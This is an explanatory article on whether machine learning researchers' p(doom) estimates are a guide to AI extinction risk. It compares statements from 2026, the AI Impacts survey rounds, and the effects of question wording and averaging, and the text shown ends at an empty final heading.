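# Are machine learning researchers' p(doom) estimates a guide to AI risk?

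## What does a p(doom) estimate say?

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Machine learning researchers give such probabilities in interviews, in surveys and on social media, and journalists and politicians quote them as evidence of how dangerous AI is. The figures run from nearly zero to above 99%. Each is a personal judgement, because no accepted model produces such a probability. Researchers also differ about what counts as doom, how soon it would have to come and what they assume about the years in between.

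### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text, at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The thread drew more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), an essay by a mathematician who thinks predictions of imminent extinction are irresponsible.

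The widely reported percentage came from Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's reply, in which he backed Coxon and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

A day later, BBC *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, whether he agreed. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1% very foolish, and said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible figure. Derbyshire's question, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), already included the 10% and the ten-year limit, so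 Hinton was judging somebody else's number.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a much higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He gives no date for the deaths, though he says human actions in the next two to ten years will settle the outcome. In a statement published in Russian in Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he said he had concluded some years ago that the risk was somewhere between 10% and 90%, could not narrow it further, and decided that the honest course was to take the middle.

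The highest figure came from Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI. He reportedly wrote that human extinction within a few years looked very likely without regulation or a coordinated slowdown among the laboratories. When asked for a percentage, he said 70% within three years. Aaj Tak's Hindi report *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* presents the 70% as the risk if neither happened, and notes that Williams thought both were still quite possible.

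That autumn, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, and added "It depends on what we do next", according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. On November 26, Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to his family. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, quotes the letter's central estimate, a coin toss on whether humanity "is destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

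### Why the numbers do not fit on one scale

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated |
| Hinton, University of Toronto | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated |
| Irving, formerly UK AI Security Institute | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none | none stated |
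| Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation and no coordinated slowdown |
| Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | one in three | AI kills humanity | ten years | "depends on what we do next" |
| Jurkovic, METR | about 50% | humanity destroyed or disempowered | end of 2030 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |

Ranking the estimates in this table's second column tells us very little, because they aren't directly comparable. Hubinger's "over 10%" is only a minimum, so someone who privately believes 45% could truthfully say it. Irving's 50% has no deadline, so someone who expects a 12% chance of extinction by 2036, and most of the danger after that, could agree with both Irving and Hubinger. Jurkovic's estimate is also 50%, but it includes futures in which people survive without power, has a deadline four years away and assumes no slowdown.

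Conditions do the most damage to any ranking. Williams's 70% is a conditional estimate: it holds only if something else happens, in his case if governments and laboratories both fail to act. Getting from there to an overall probability takes two more numbers:

P(extinction) = P(extinction if nobody acts) × P(nobody acts) + P(extinction if somebody acts) × P(somebody acts)

Suppose someone accepts Williams's 70% as the three-year risk if nobody acts, puts the risk at 4% if somebody does, and thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will. (The 4% and 10% are invented.) The overall risk is then 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.90, or 10.6%. That person could cite both Williams's "70%" and Hubinger's "over 10%" without contradiction. Williams's overall figure must also be below 70% if he thinks the measures he calls for would help.

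Some news reports also changed the details. Coxon had written that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" without giving a percentage, while Hubinger had given a percentage for a ten-year period. Within two weeks, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) had combined the two statements into a single forecast and attributed it to one "whistleblower". The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* also has "this decade", although the article itself has the wording right. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would amount to a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so the altered version more than doubles the claimed risk for that period.

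Dario Amodei's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates are about different claims. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10–25% for a civilisational catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, is nearly certain of extinction if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) is therefore wrong to call their figures, along with Hinton's and Hubinger's, "different numbers on the same claim".

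The meaning of an estimate also depends on the speaker's purpose in giving it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton gave 10–20% on CNN and in the same interview described anyone who estimates such things as "really just making a wild guess". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, later objected that the figure had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything; he wanted people to grasp that the risk was serious, and nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over (凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026, relaying the *Guardian*). In a question session at METR in June 2024, he had given two figures, above 50% as his own impression and 10–20% once he had taken everything into account. Both are honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?", but a list with one figure per person would leave one out.

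### Extinction, disempowerment and takeover

The largest source of confusion about p(doom) is which event "doom" refers to. Extinction means nobody is left alive. Severe disempowerment means people permanently lose the ability to steer their own future, though perhaps many of them live comfortably. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its wishes, can lead to either.

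Any of these can happen without the others. People might use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, which would be extinction without a takeover. In an AFP interview published in Prothom Alo as *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he thinks human misuse is the greater danger over the next year or two. A takeover might leave most people alive. And humanity could lose its power through a long series of voluntary decisions to delegate, without any system seizing it.

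Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, distinguishes losing control of AI from most people dying. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without sturdier alignment, and says most people may die if that happens (El Balad, *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات*). In April 2023, he gave about 20% for an AI takeover, about 20% for the deaths of most or all people, with some overlap between the two, and about 50% for humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. Press reports and lists of p(doom) values usually show the 50%, but the 20% takeover estimate is more useful to someone asking about takeover.

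Two people may also give the same p(doom) while imagining different outcomes. *Taboo P(doom)*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of one person who imagines AI taking humans apart for their atoms and another who imagines a slow disempowerment in which no one dies. Measures that would prevent one outcome might do nothing to prevent the other. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, on the same forum, similarly complains that "doom" might mean takeover, extinction, extinction through takeover or the loss of all value. The commenter suggests estimating the probability of takeover by itself, under stated assumptions about how the AI behaves and how large a lead its developer has. Estimates of this kind are more useful than a single p(doom), but they are rare in public statements.

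### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler. He complained that people consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that they did so because alarming numbers attract attention. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given a probability of 0.5 in a book on the dangers of the century. The comment was about the end of the world in general and did not mention AI.

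Over the following years the expression came to refer specifically to AI, and AI researchers and the rationalist community (the writers around LessWrong) used it as shorthand. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of catastrophe. As the term spread, people began to object to it. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some possible meanings: that AI kills us within 5–10 years, that it kills us within 80–200 years, that we die shortly after artificial general intelligence arrives (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), or that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. King estimates that there are about ten more, and concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should drop the term.

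### Probability as a degree of belief

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The textbook way to measure a subjective probability is through bets: if you would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains tomorrow, your probability of rain is 10%. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* points out that bets don't work for an apocalypse. A winning ticket would be worthless because nobody would be left to pay out or collect. A comparison works better. Saying 10% means you consider the event exactly as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten balls.

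Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". He is right if he means that they are not based on measurement. But a subjective probability can still be careful or careless, and the person who holds it can give reasons for it.

Odds express the same belief as a ratio. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 10% is 1 to 9, 50% is 1 to 1 and 70% is 7 to 3. Odds are useful for judging how far an estimate has moved. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, from 1/99 to 1/9. Going from 50% to 59% also adds nine points but raises the odds by less than half. Irving's range of 10% to 90% sounds noncommittal and spans a factor of 81 in odds.

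Many people's estimates can be summarized by a median or a mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose five researchers say 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 20%, and most of it comes from one person. If that person's estimate drops to 30%, the mean halves to 10% but the median stays at 5%. A reported rise or fall in the average may therefore reflect a few people at the top of the range. It also helps to know the spread. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median was 10%, a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, and a quarter were 25% or higher.

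Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters testable in this way by insisting on a measurable event and a deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting for the deadline is not a satisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction. Survival would tell us little too. If humanity is alive in 2036, that will fit an estimate of 1%, fit 10% nearly as well, and be unsurprising even at 50%. Harford suggests a partial solution, which is to check forecasts of smaller AI disasters, measured in money or thousands of lives, because the results might tell us something about larger ones.

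### Level and change

People who cite p(doom) as evidence usually rely on one of two claims, often without separating them, though either could be true while the other is false. The first is that the risk is somewhere near 10%, or at least far from negligible, because researchers say 10%. The second is that the risk has gone up, because researchers used to say 5% and now say 10%.

One reason to take the size of these estimates seriously is that researchers know the systems well and often see results before the public does. If many of them, asked separately, give estimates of several per cent or more, an outsider has some reason to doubt that the true figure is one in a million. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the estimates come from no validated method and that a probability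 has no authority of its own. A *Washington Post* editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, adds that AI developers have no "special knowledge" of machines that do not yet exist. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book on prediction The Irish Times discusses, takes how widely the estimates vary as a sign that forecasters are clueless. These objections weaken the case for 10%, but they don't support 0.1%, because a probability that nobody can estimate is not necessarily small.

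A change in a researcher's p(doom) estimate can be informative even if the estimate itself is wrong, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy still shows whether its owner is gaining weight. A researcher with a gloomy temperament or a broad definition of doom may give the wrong number but still revise it in the right direction when the evidence changes. The change is informative only if the event, the deadline and the conditions stay fixed between estimates, and if the researcher is responding to evidence about AI rather than to colleagues' mood or a frightening headline.

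Estimates from 2026 show how an unchanged number can mislead. Hinton first spoke of roughly 10% in 2023 and still called 10% reasonable in September 2026. But 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) also reports that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The same percentage over a much shorter period is a far more alarming forecast. Irving does not expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% until humanity has either survived the danger or failed to. Evidence could still move his estimate a long way within that range, but readers would see the change only if he reported something more precise than the midpoint.

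## What have surveys of machine learning researchers found?

The people who gave the September 2026 estimates chose to speak publicly, and most of them also chose which event and deadline their estimates covered. Survey respondents all answer an identically worded question, and they include researchers who never post about doom. In the newest large survey, about half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more.

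### The poll of 2012–13

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an influential early poll by two Oxford philosophers. In 2012 and 2013, they questioned four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They sent 549 invitations and got 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of about one in three, including 18% for the worst, which Müller and Bostrom labelled an existential catastrophe.

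That 18% depended heavily on which groups were surveyed. The average was 24% among people from the conferences on general intelligence and 8% among the most cited authors, only 29 of whom replied. Müller and Bostrom would have got a different overall average with a different mix of groups, so the 18% is a poor starting point for a trend.

### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has carried out four times. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who published at certain leading venues in a given year, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Since 2023 they have also included three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine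 Learning Research* (JMLR).

| Round | Venues sampled | Invitations | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,270 | 738 |
| October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | over 20,000 | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | same six as in 2023 | 19,874 | 1,580 |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions. The invitations obscure the survey's topic so that they don't especially attract people worried about AI. AI Impacts pays respondents and sends many reminders. Before using a question, it has test respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how they interpret it. It has also kept nearly all the questions identical from round to round, which makes it possible to compare results over time.

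Respondents are asked about extinction twice. One question has them assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes much like Müller and Bostrom's, the worst of which is "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their estimates are therefore conditional on HLMI arriving, and the "e.g." means this outcome can also include disasters that people survive.

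At the end, each respondent also gets one of these direct questions at random:

- **The general question:** how likely are future advances in AI to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"?
- **The control question:** how likely is that same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems"?
- **The century question:** how likely are future advances in AI to cause that outcome within the next 100 years? AI Impacts added this version in 2023.

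The control question comes closest to asking about an AI takeover. The general question also covers catastrophes without a takeover, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent, so someone could answer 15% and still think a takeover very unlikely. Neither question has a deadline, so a respondent may be thinking of 2035 or of 2300.

| Round | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
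| 2016 | extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | 5% | |
| 2022 | extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | 5% | |
| 2022 | general | 5% | |
| 2022 | control | 10% | |
| 2023 | extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | 5% | |
| 2023 | general | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | control | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | century | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024 | general | 10% | 18.3% |

AI Impacts got higher answers when it asked about extinction through loss of control than when it asked about extinction through AI in general. The first is one kind of the second, so its answers should not be higher. The difference is a framing effect, which means it comes from how AI Impacts worded the questions.

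In the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts, 97% of respondents answered one of the two kinds of extinction question and 95% answered the other. Some readers have wrongly concluded that most respondents skipped the subject, because each direct question was randomly assigned to only part of the sample. Small numbers are a stronger objection to the 2022 survey, in which only 149 people answered the general question and 162 answered the control question.

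Respondents in the early rounds also disagreed a good deal, which the 5% medians don't show. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and a quarter gave it a 0% chance.

### The spread of answers in 2023

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 round as a rerun of the earlier two. The round was large enough to show the disagreement among researchers clearly. About half the sample was asked the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that also put the question to an audience at Harvard, reports that the researchers' 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

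The mean is three times the median because the answers were very lopsided. At least half the respondents said 5% or less, so the lower half contributed no more than 2.5 points to the mean. The other 13.7 points came from the upper half, whose answers must have averaged at least 27%. "Researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 16%" are both accurate reports of the same data, but neither conveys that a sizeable minority of the field thinks the danger is several times greater, or that many others think it is close to nil.

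Language models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 models answered the general question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

The 14.4% that people often quote as the survey's average p(doom) is the mean answer to the century question, which only about a quarter of the respondents saw. That question covers only the next hundred years, so someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity in 150 years should include that possibility when answering the general question but not when answering this one. Quoting the 14.4% without the hundred-year limit misquotes the result.

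The mistake gets worse when people compare rounds. The mean answer to the general question rose 2.1 points, from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. Comparing the 2024 figure with the 14.4% from 2023, which comes from a different question, makes the rise look like 3.9 points.

### Optimists who worry and pessimists who hope

Most respondents to the question about five outcomes gave some probability to both good and bad ones, so the wide spread is not a split between one camp expecting paradise and another expecting ruin. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give 30% to extremely good, 30% to good, 20% to neutral, 12% to bad and 8% to extremely bad. This person is a net optimist, with 60% on the good outcomes and 20% on the bad ones, but still puts an 8% chance on something like human extinction.

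*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) were optimistic on balance but saw at least a 5% chance of disaster. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

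AI Impacts concludes that few researchers are confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI. The evidence supports this, although 5% is a low threshold and some people may give that figure only because zero seems rash. Still, the pattern suggests that a researcher's p(doom) is an unreliable guide to their general outlook. Someone who says 10% may be enthusiastic about AI and want more of it soon.

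### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The previous round had 2,778 respondents, so the project's website is wrong to call the new one the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, so non-response bias (those who reply may differ in their views from those who don't) is harder to dismiss in the newest round.

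The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled the answers to all three direct questions, from 1,489 people. The pooled mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. These figures match the December 2024 survey that Hanania cites, in which a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower. The middle half of respondents therefore gave estimates ranging from 1% to about 25%, which differ by a factor of 33 in odds.

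The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% is the result most likely to make news, but a small shift in answers can produce it. People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%. When many answers are at 5% and many are at 10%, the median jumps to 10% once slightly more than half the sample answers 10% or more. Suppose that 490 people in a thousand say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less. The median is 5%. If twenty people move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, although 98% of respondents have not changed their answers.

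Something similar may have happened between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. In the pooled 2024 data, 51% of answers were 10% or higher, just enough to bring the median to 10%. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. The mean does not jump in this way, and on the general question it rose by 2.1 percentage points, about an eighth of its earlier value. Even some of that small rise could be due to differences in who replied, since the two surveys used different samples. The data are consistent with researchers being somewhat more worried at the end of 2024, but give little support to the idea that their worry doubled.

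In the same round, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. For large-scale manipulation of public opinion the figure was 77%, and for powerful AI with badly set goals it was 46%. Respondents were split almost evenly on speed, with 34% most optimistic about the future if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. They agreed more about AI safety research, which 72% thought should have more or much more support.

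In a larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) let respondents name their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the findings above, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the long run and still worry mostly about deepfakes, which are here already. The result is evidence that doom doesn't preoccupy the typical researcher, but it is very little evidence of how likely that researcher thinks doom is.

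AI Impacts cautions that its sample does not represent the whole AI industry. The leading companies have published less and less at the conferences it draws on, so their staff are probably underrepresented. A survey of people who had published there in 2023 also leaves out anyone whose first paper there came later.

The most important limitation of the newest large survey of machine learning researchers is its date. Respondents answered 21 months before Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his estimate, and they had not seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The survey's 10% median therefore doesn't show that the wider field looked at the same evidence as Hubinger and agreed with his "over 10%", though the two figures are often quoted together as if it did. The median also has no ten-year deadline, unlike his estimate. Researchers may well be more worried now, or less, but we can't tell which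 from the survey.

### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

In one small survey conducted after those events, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports more of the results. 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These answers don't give probabilities, however, since a person could call an event plausible while putting its chance at 2%. When Cybernews asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse, 28.2% chose structural effects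 such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, so here too some respondents seem to have been both hopeful and worried.

The difference between the 51% from December 2024 and Cybernews's "more than four in ten" doesn't show that worry has fallen. Cybernews asked about a catastrophe this century, which need not be existential, while two of the three questions behind the 51% had no time limit. Cybernews also defined researchers more loosely. Anyone who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, could qualify, whereas AI Impacts requires a publication at one of six selective venues.

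The sample is also very small. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 participants at random from the whole field, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points either way. Of the participants, 43.7% were from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America, and their specialities ranged from alignment to automated planning. The timing is another problem, because they answered about a month after Coxon's resignation, while it was still in the news. Cybernews has no earlier survey with the same questions, so there is no way to tell how similar researchers would have answered in August.

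## Do the answers depend on the wording and on who replies?

The answers depend on both, and the reported figure also depends on how the survey team averages them. Wording is the most serious problem. In one experiment on the public, asking the question differently changed the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about 750,000, and there is little evidence that machine learning researchers are unaffected by such changes. Selective replies may make the field look more or less worried than it is, but they can't have produced the whole result. The same set of answers can give 5% or 20%, depending on which average the team uses.

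### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran an experiment on question format as part of a 2023 study of existential risk. The subjects were college graduates with no special knowledge of the topic. Some gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. Others filled in the X in "1 in X" after reading the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, puts the ratio between the medians at 750,000. For existential risk from AI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude.

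The people who answered in odds rated extinction fifty times less likely than the lightning death they had just read about. They may have taken the examples as a hint about what size of number to give. The percentage format is a hint too, because it makes people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and hardly anyone writes 0.00001%. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. The experiment also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, but it suggests that many of these people had no settled probability in mind before they were asked.

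Machine learning researchers work with probabilities, which might make them harder to sway, but *Thousands of AI Authors* says they may be open to a similar effect. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons for doubting this in AI Impacts' FAQ. A researcher who believes the probability is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a minuscule number. Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect.

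These are good arguments against the idea that respondents who write "5%" mean one in a million, but they are weaker against the possibility of a smaller error. Joshua Blake, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), guesses that many respondents put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and he treats the median as an upper limit on what researchers believe. Someone who would settle on 1% after an hour's thought could easily write 5% in a 15-minute survey.

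Grace also argues that if examples of rare events brought people to their senses, those who had thought longest about AI risk should give the lowest estimates, having met such examples along the way. They don't. On the direct extinction questions in 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about them little. (People who are already worried may also think about the subject more, so this doesn't show that thinking raises the estimate.)

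The appendix to *Thousands of AI Authors* reports a much larger contrast, which readers have reason to distrust. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%. Unless the two tables define the groups differently, one of them is wrong.

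### Every task and every occupation

Wording also changes researchers' answers about how fast AI will improve, a subject they know well. In the ESPAI's December 2024 round, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence), and asked others the same about every occupation. Portfolio reports that respondents' forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

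A gap of 56 years is very hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job. Slow employers and cautious regulators can't explain the delay, because AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Perhaps some respondents read it that way too.

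*Thousands of AI Authors* found a gap of about 70 years between answers to the two questions in the 2023 round. It says the cause is unknown but lists some differences that might have contributed. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may well give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task".

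Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts asked half the respondents to the 2023 tasks question how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half what the chance was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

These results matter for any p(doom) with a deadline. Someone who expects full automation around 2098 has little reason to fear an AI takeover by 2036, but would have more if they expected full automation in 2042. If the same researcher could give either date depending on the question, their ten-year p(doom) could be just as unstable.

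The questions about tasks and occupations give different dates, but both show that researchers' timelines have shortened. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations 48 years closer. By the end of 2024, they had moved another 5 and 18 years closer, respectively.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Survey results are sometimes reported as answers to a different question from the one people were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects predictions from experts, trained forecasters and the public. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose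 the rapid scenario. The institute announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the national vote doesn't give that candidate a 55% chance of winning, which might be 80% or 90%. Consider three panelists:

- One is sure that about 23% of the panel will vote for the rapid scenario and that most of the others will vote for the moderate one. This panelist answers 23% but gives the rapid scenario almost no chance of coming out on top.
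- Another thinks the evidence will be so clear by 2030 that everyone will agree, with a 23% chance that they all choose the rapid scenario. Averaging over the possibilities, this panelist also answers 23%.
- A third believes exactly the same but reports the likeliest result, and answers 0%.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the institute's report, defended the design. He argued that people will disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that asking about the panel's verdict gives the institute something it can score and reward. That is a sensible reason to ask the question, but the answers still aren't probabilities of the scenarios. In December 2025 the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario.

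Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress, including AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Without a slower option, the list might push answers upwards. Murphy replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. They did not settle this point. To do so, the institute would have to give some panelists a different list and compare the answers.

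### Does agreement among the ESPAI's risk questions help?

AI Impacts compares versions of the question, and in 2023 its four risk questions all had median answers of 5% or 10%. Grace takes this as evidence that the result doesn't depend on wording.

AI Impacts' comparison of four versions of the question is evidence that certain changes matter little, such as adding a limit of a hundred years. But all four versions ask for a percentage and mention human extinction, and none gives examples of rare events, so AI Impacts has not varied the things the Forecasting Research Institute varied. The obvious test would be to give a random half of the researchers the "1 in X" version with the lightning example.

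The answers also agree a little too closely. The median is 5% both for a catastrophe in the next hundred years and for one at any time, though the first can't be more likely than the second and many people would think it noticeably less likely. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger falls within those hundred years. It's at least as plausible that they choose 5% as a round number for a risk that seems small but real, whatever the details of the question.

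The means agree less well than the medians. The extremely bad outcome got 9% on average in the five-outcome question, against 16.2% in the general question. One would expect the five-outcome figure to be higher, since that question assumes that very powerful AI exists. The format probably explains much of the difference, because every percentage point given to the extremely bad outcome has to be taken from another outcome. Still, the means differ by less than a factor of two, which is tiny compared with the factor of 750,000.

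Grace also acknowledges that it is unclear what respondents had in mind. Some mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of their estimates. The question asked about extinction or disempowerment, but some headlines reported the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

### The researchers who objected

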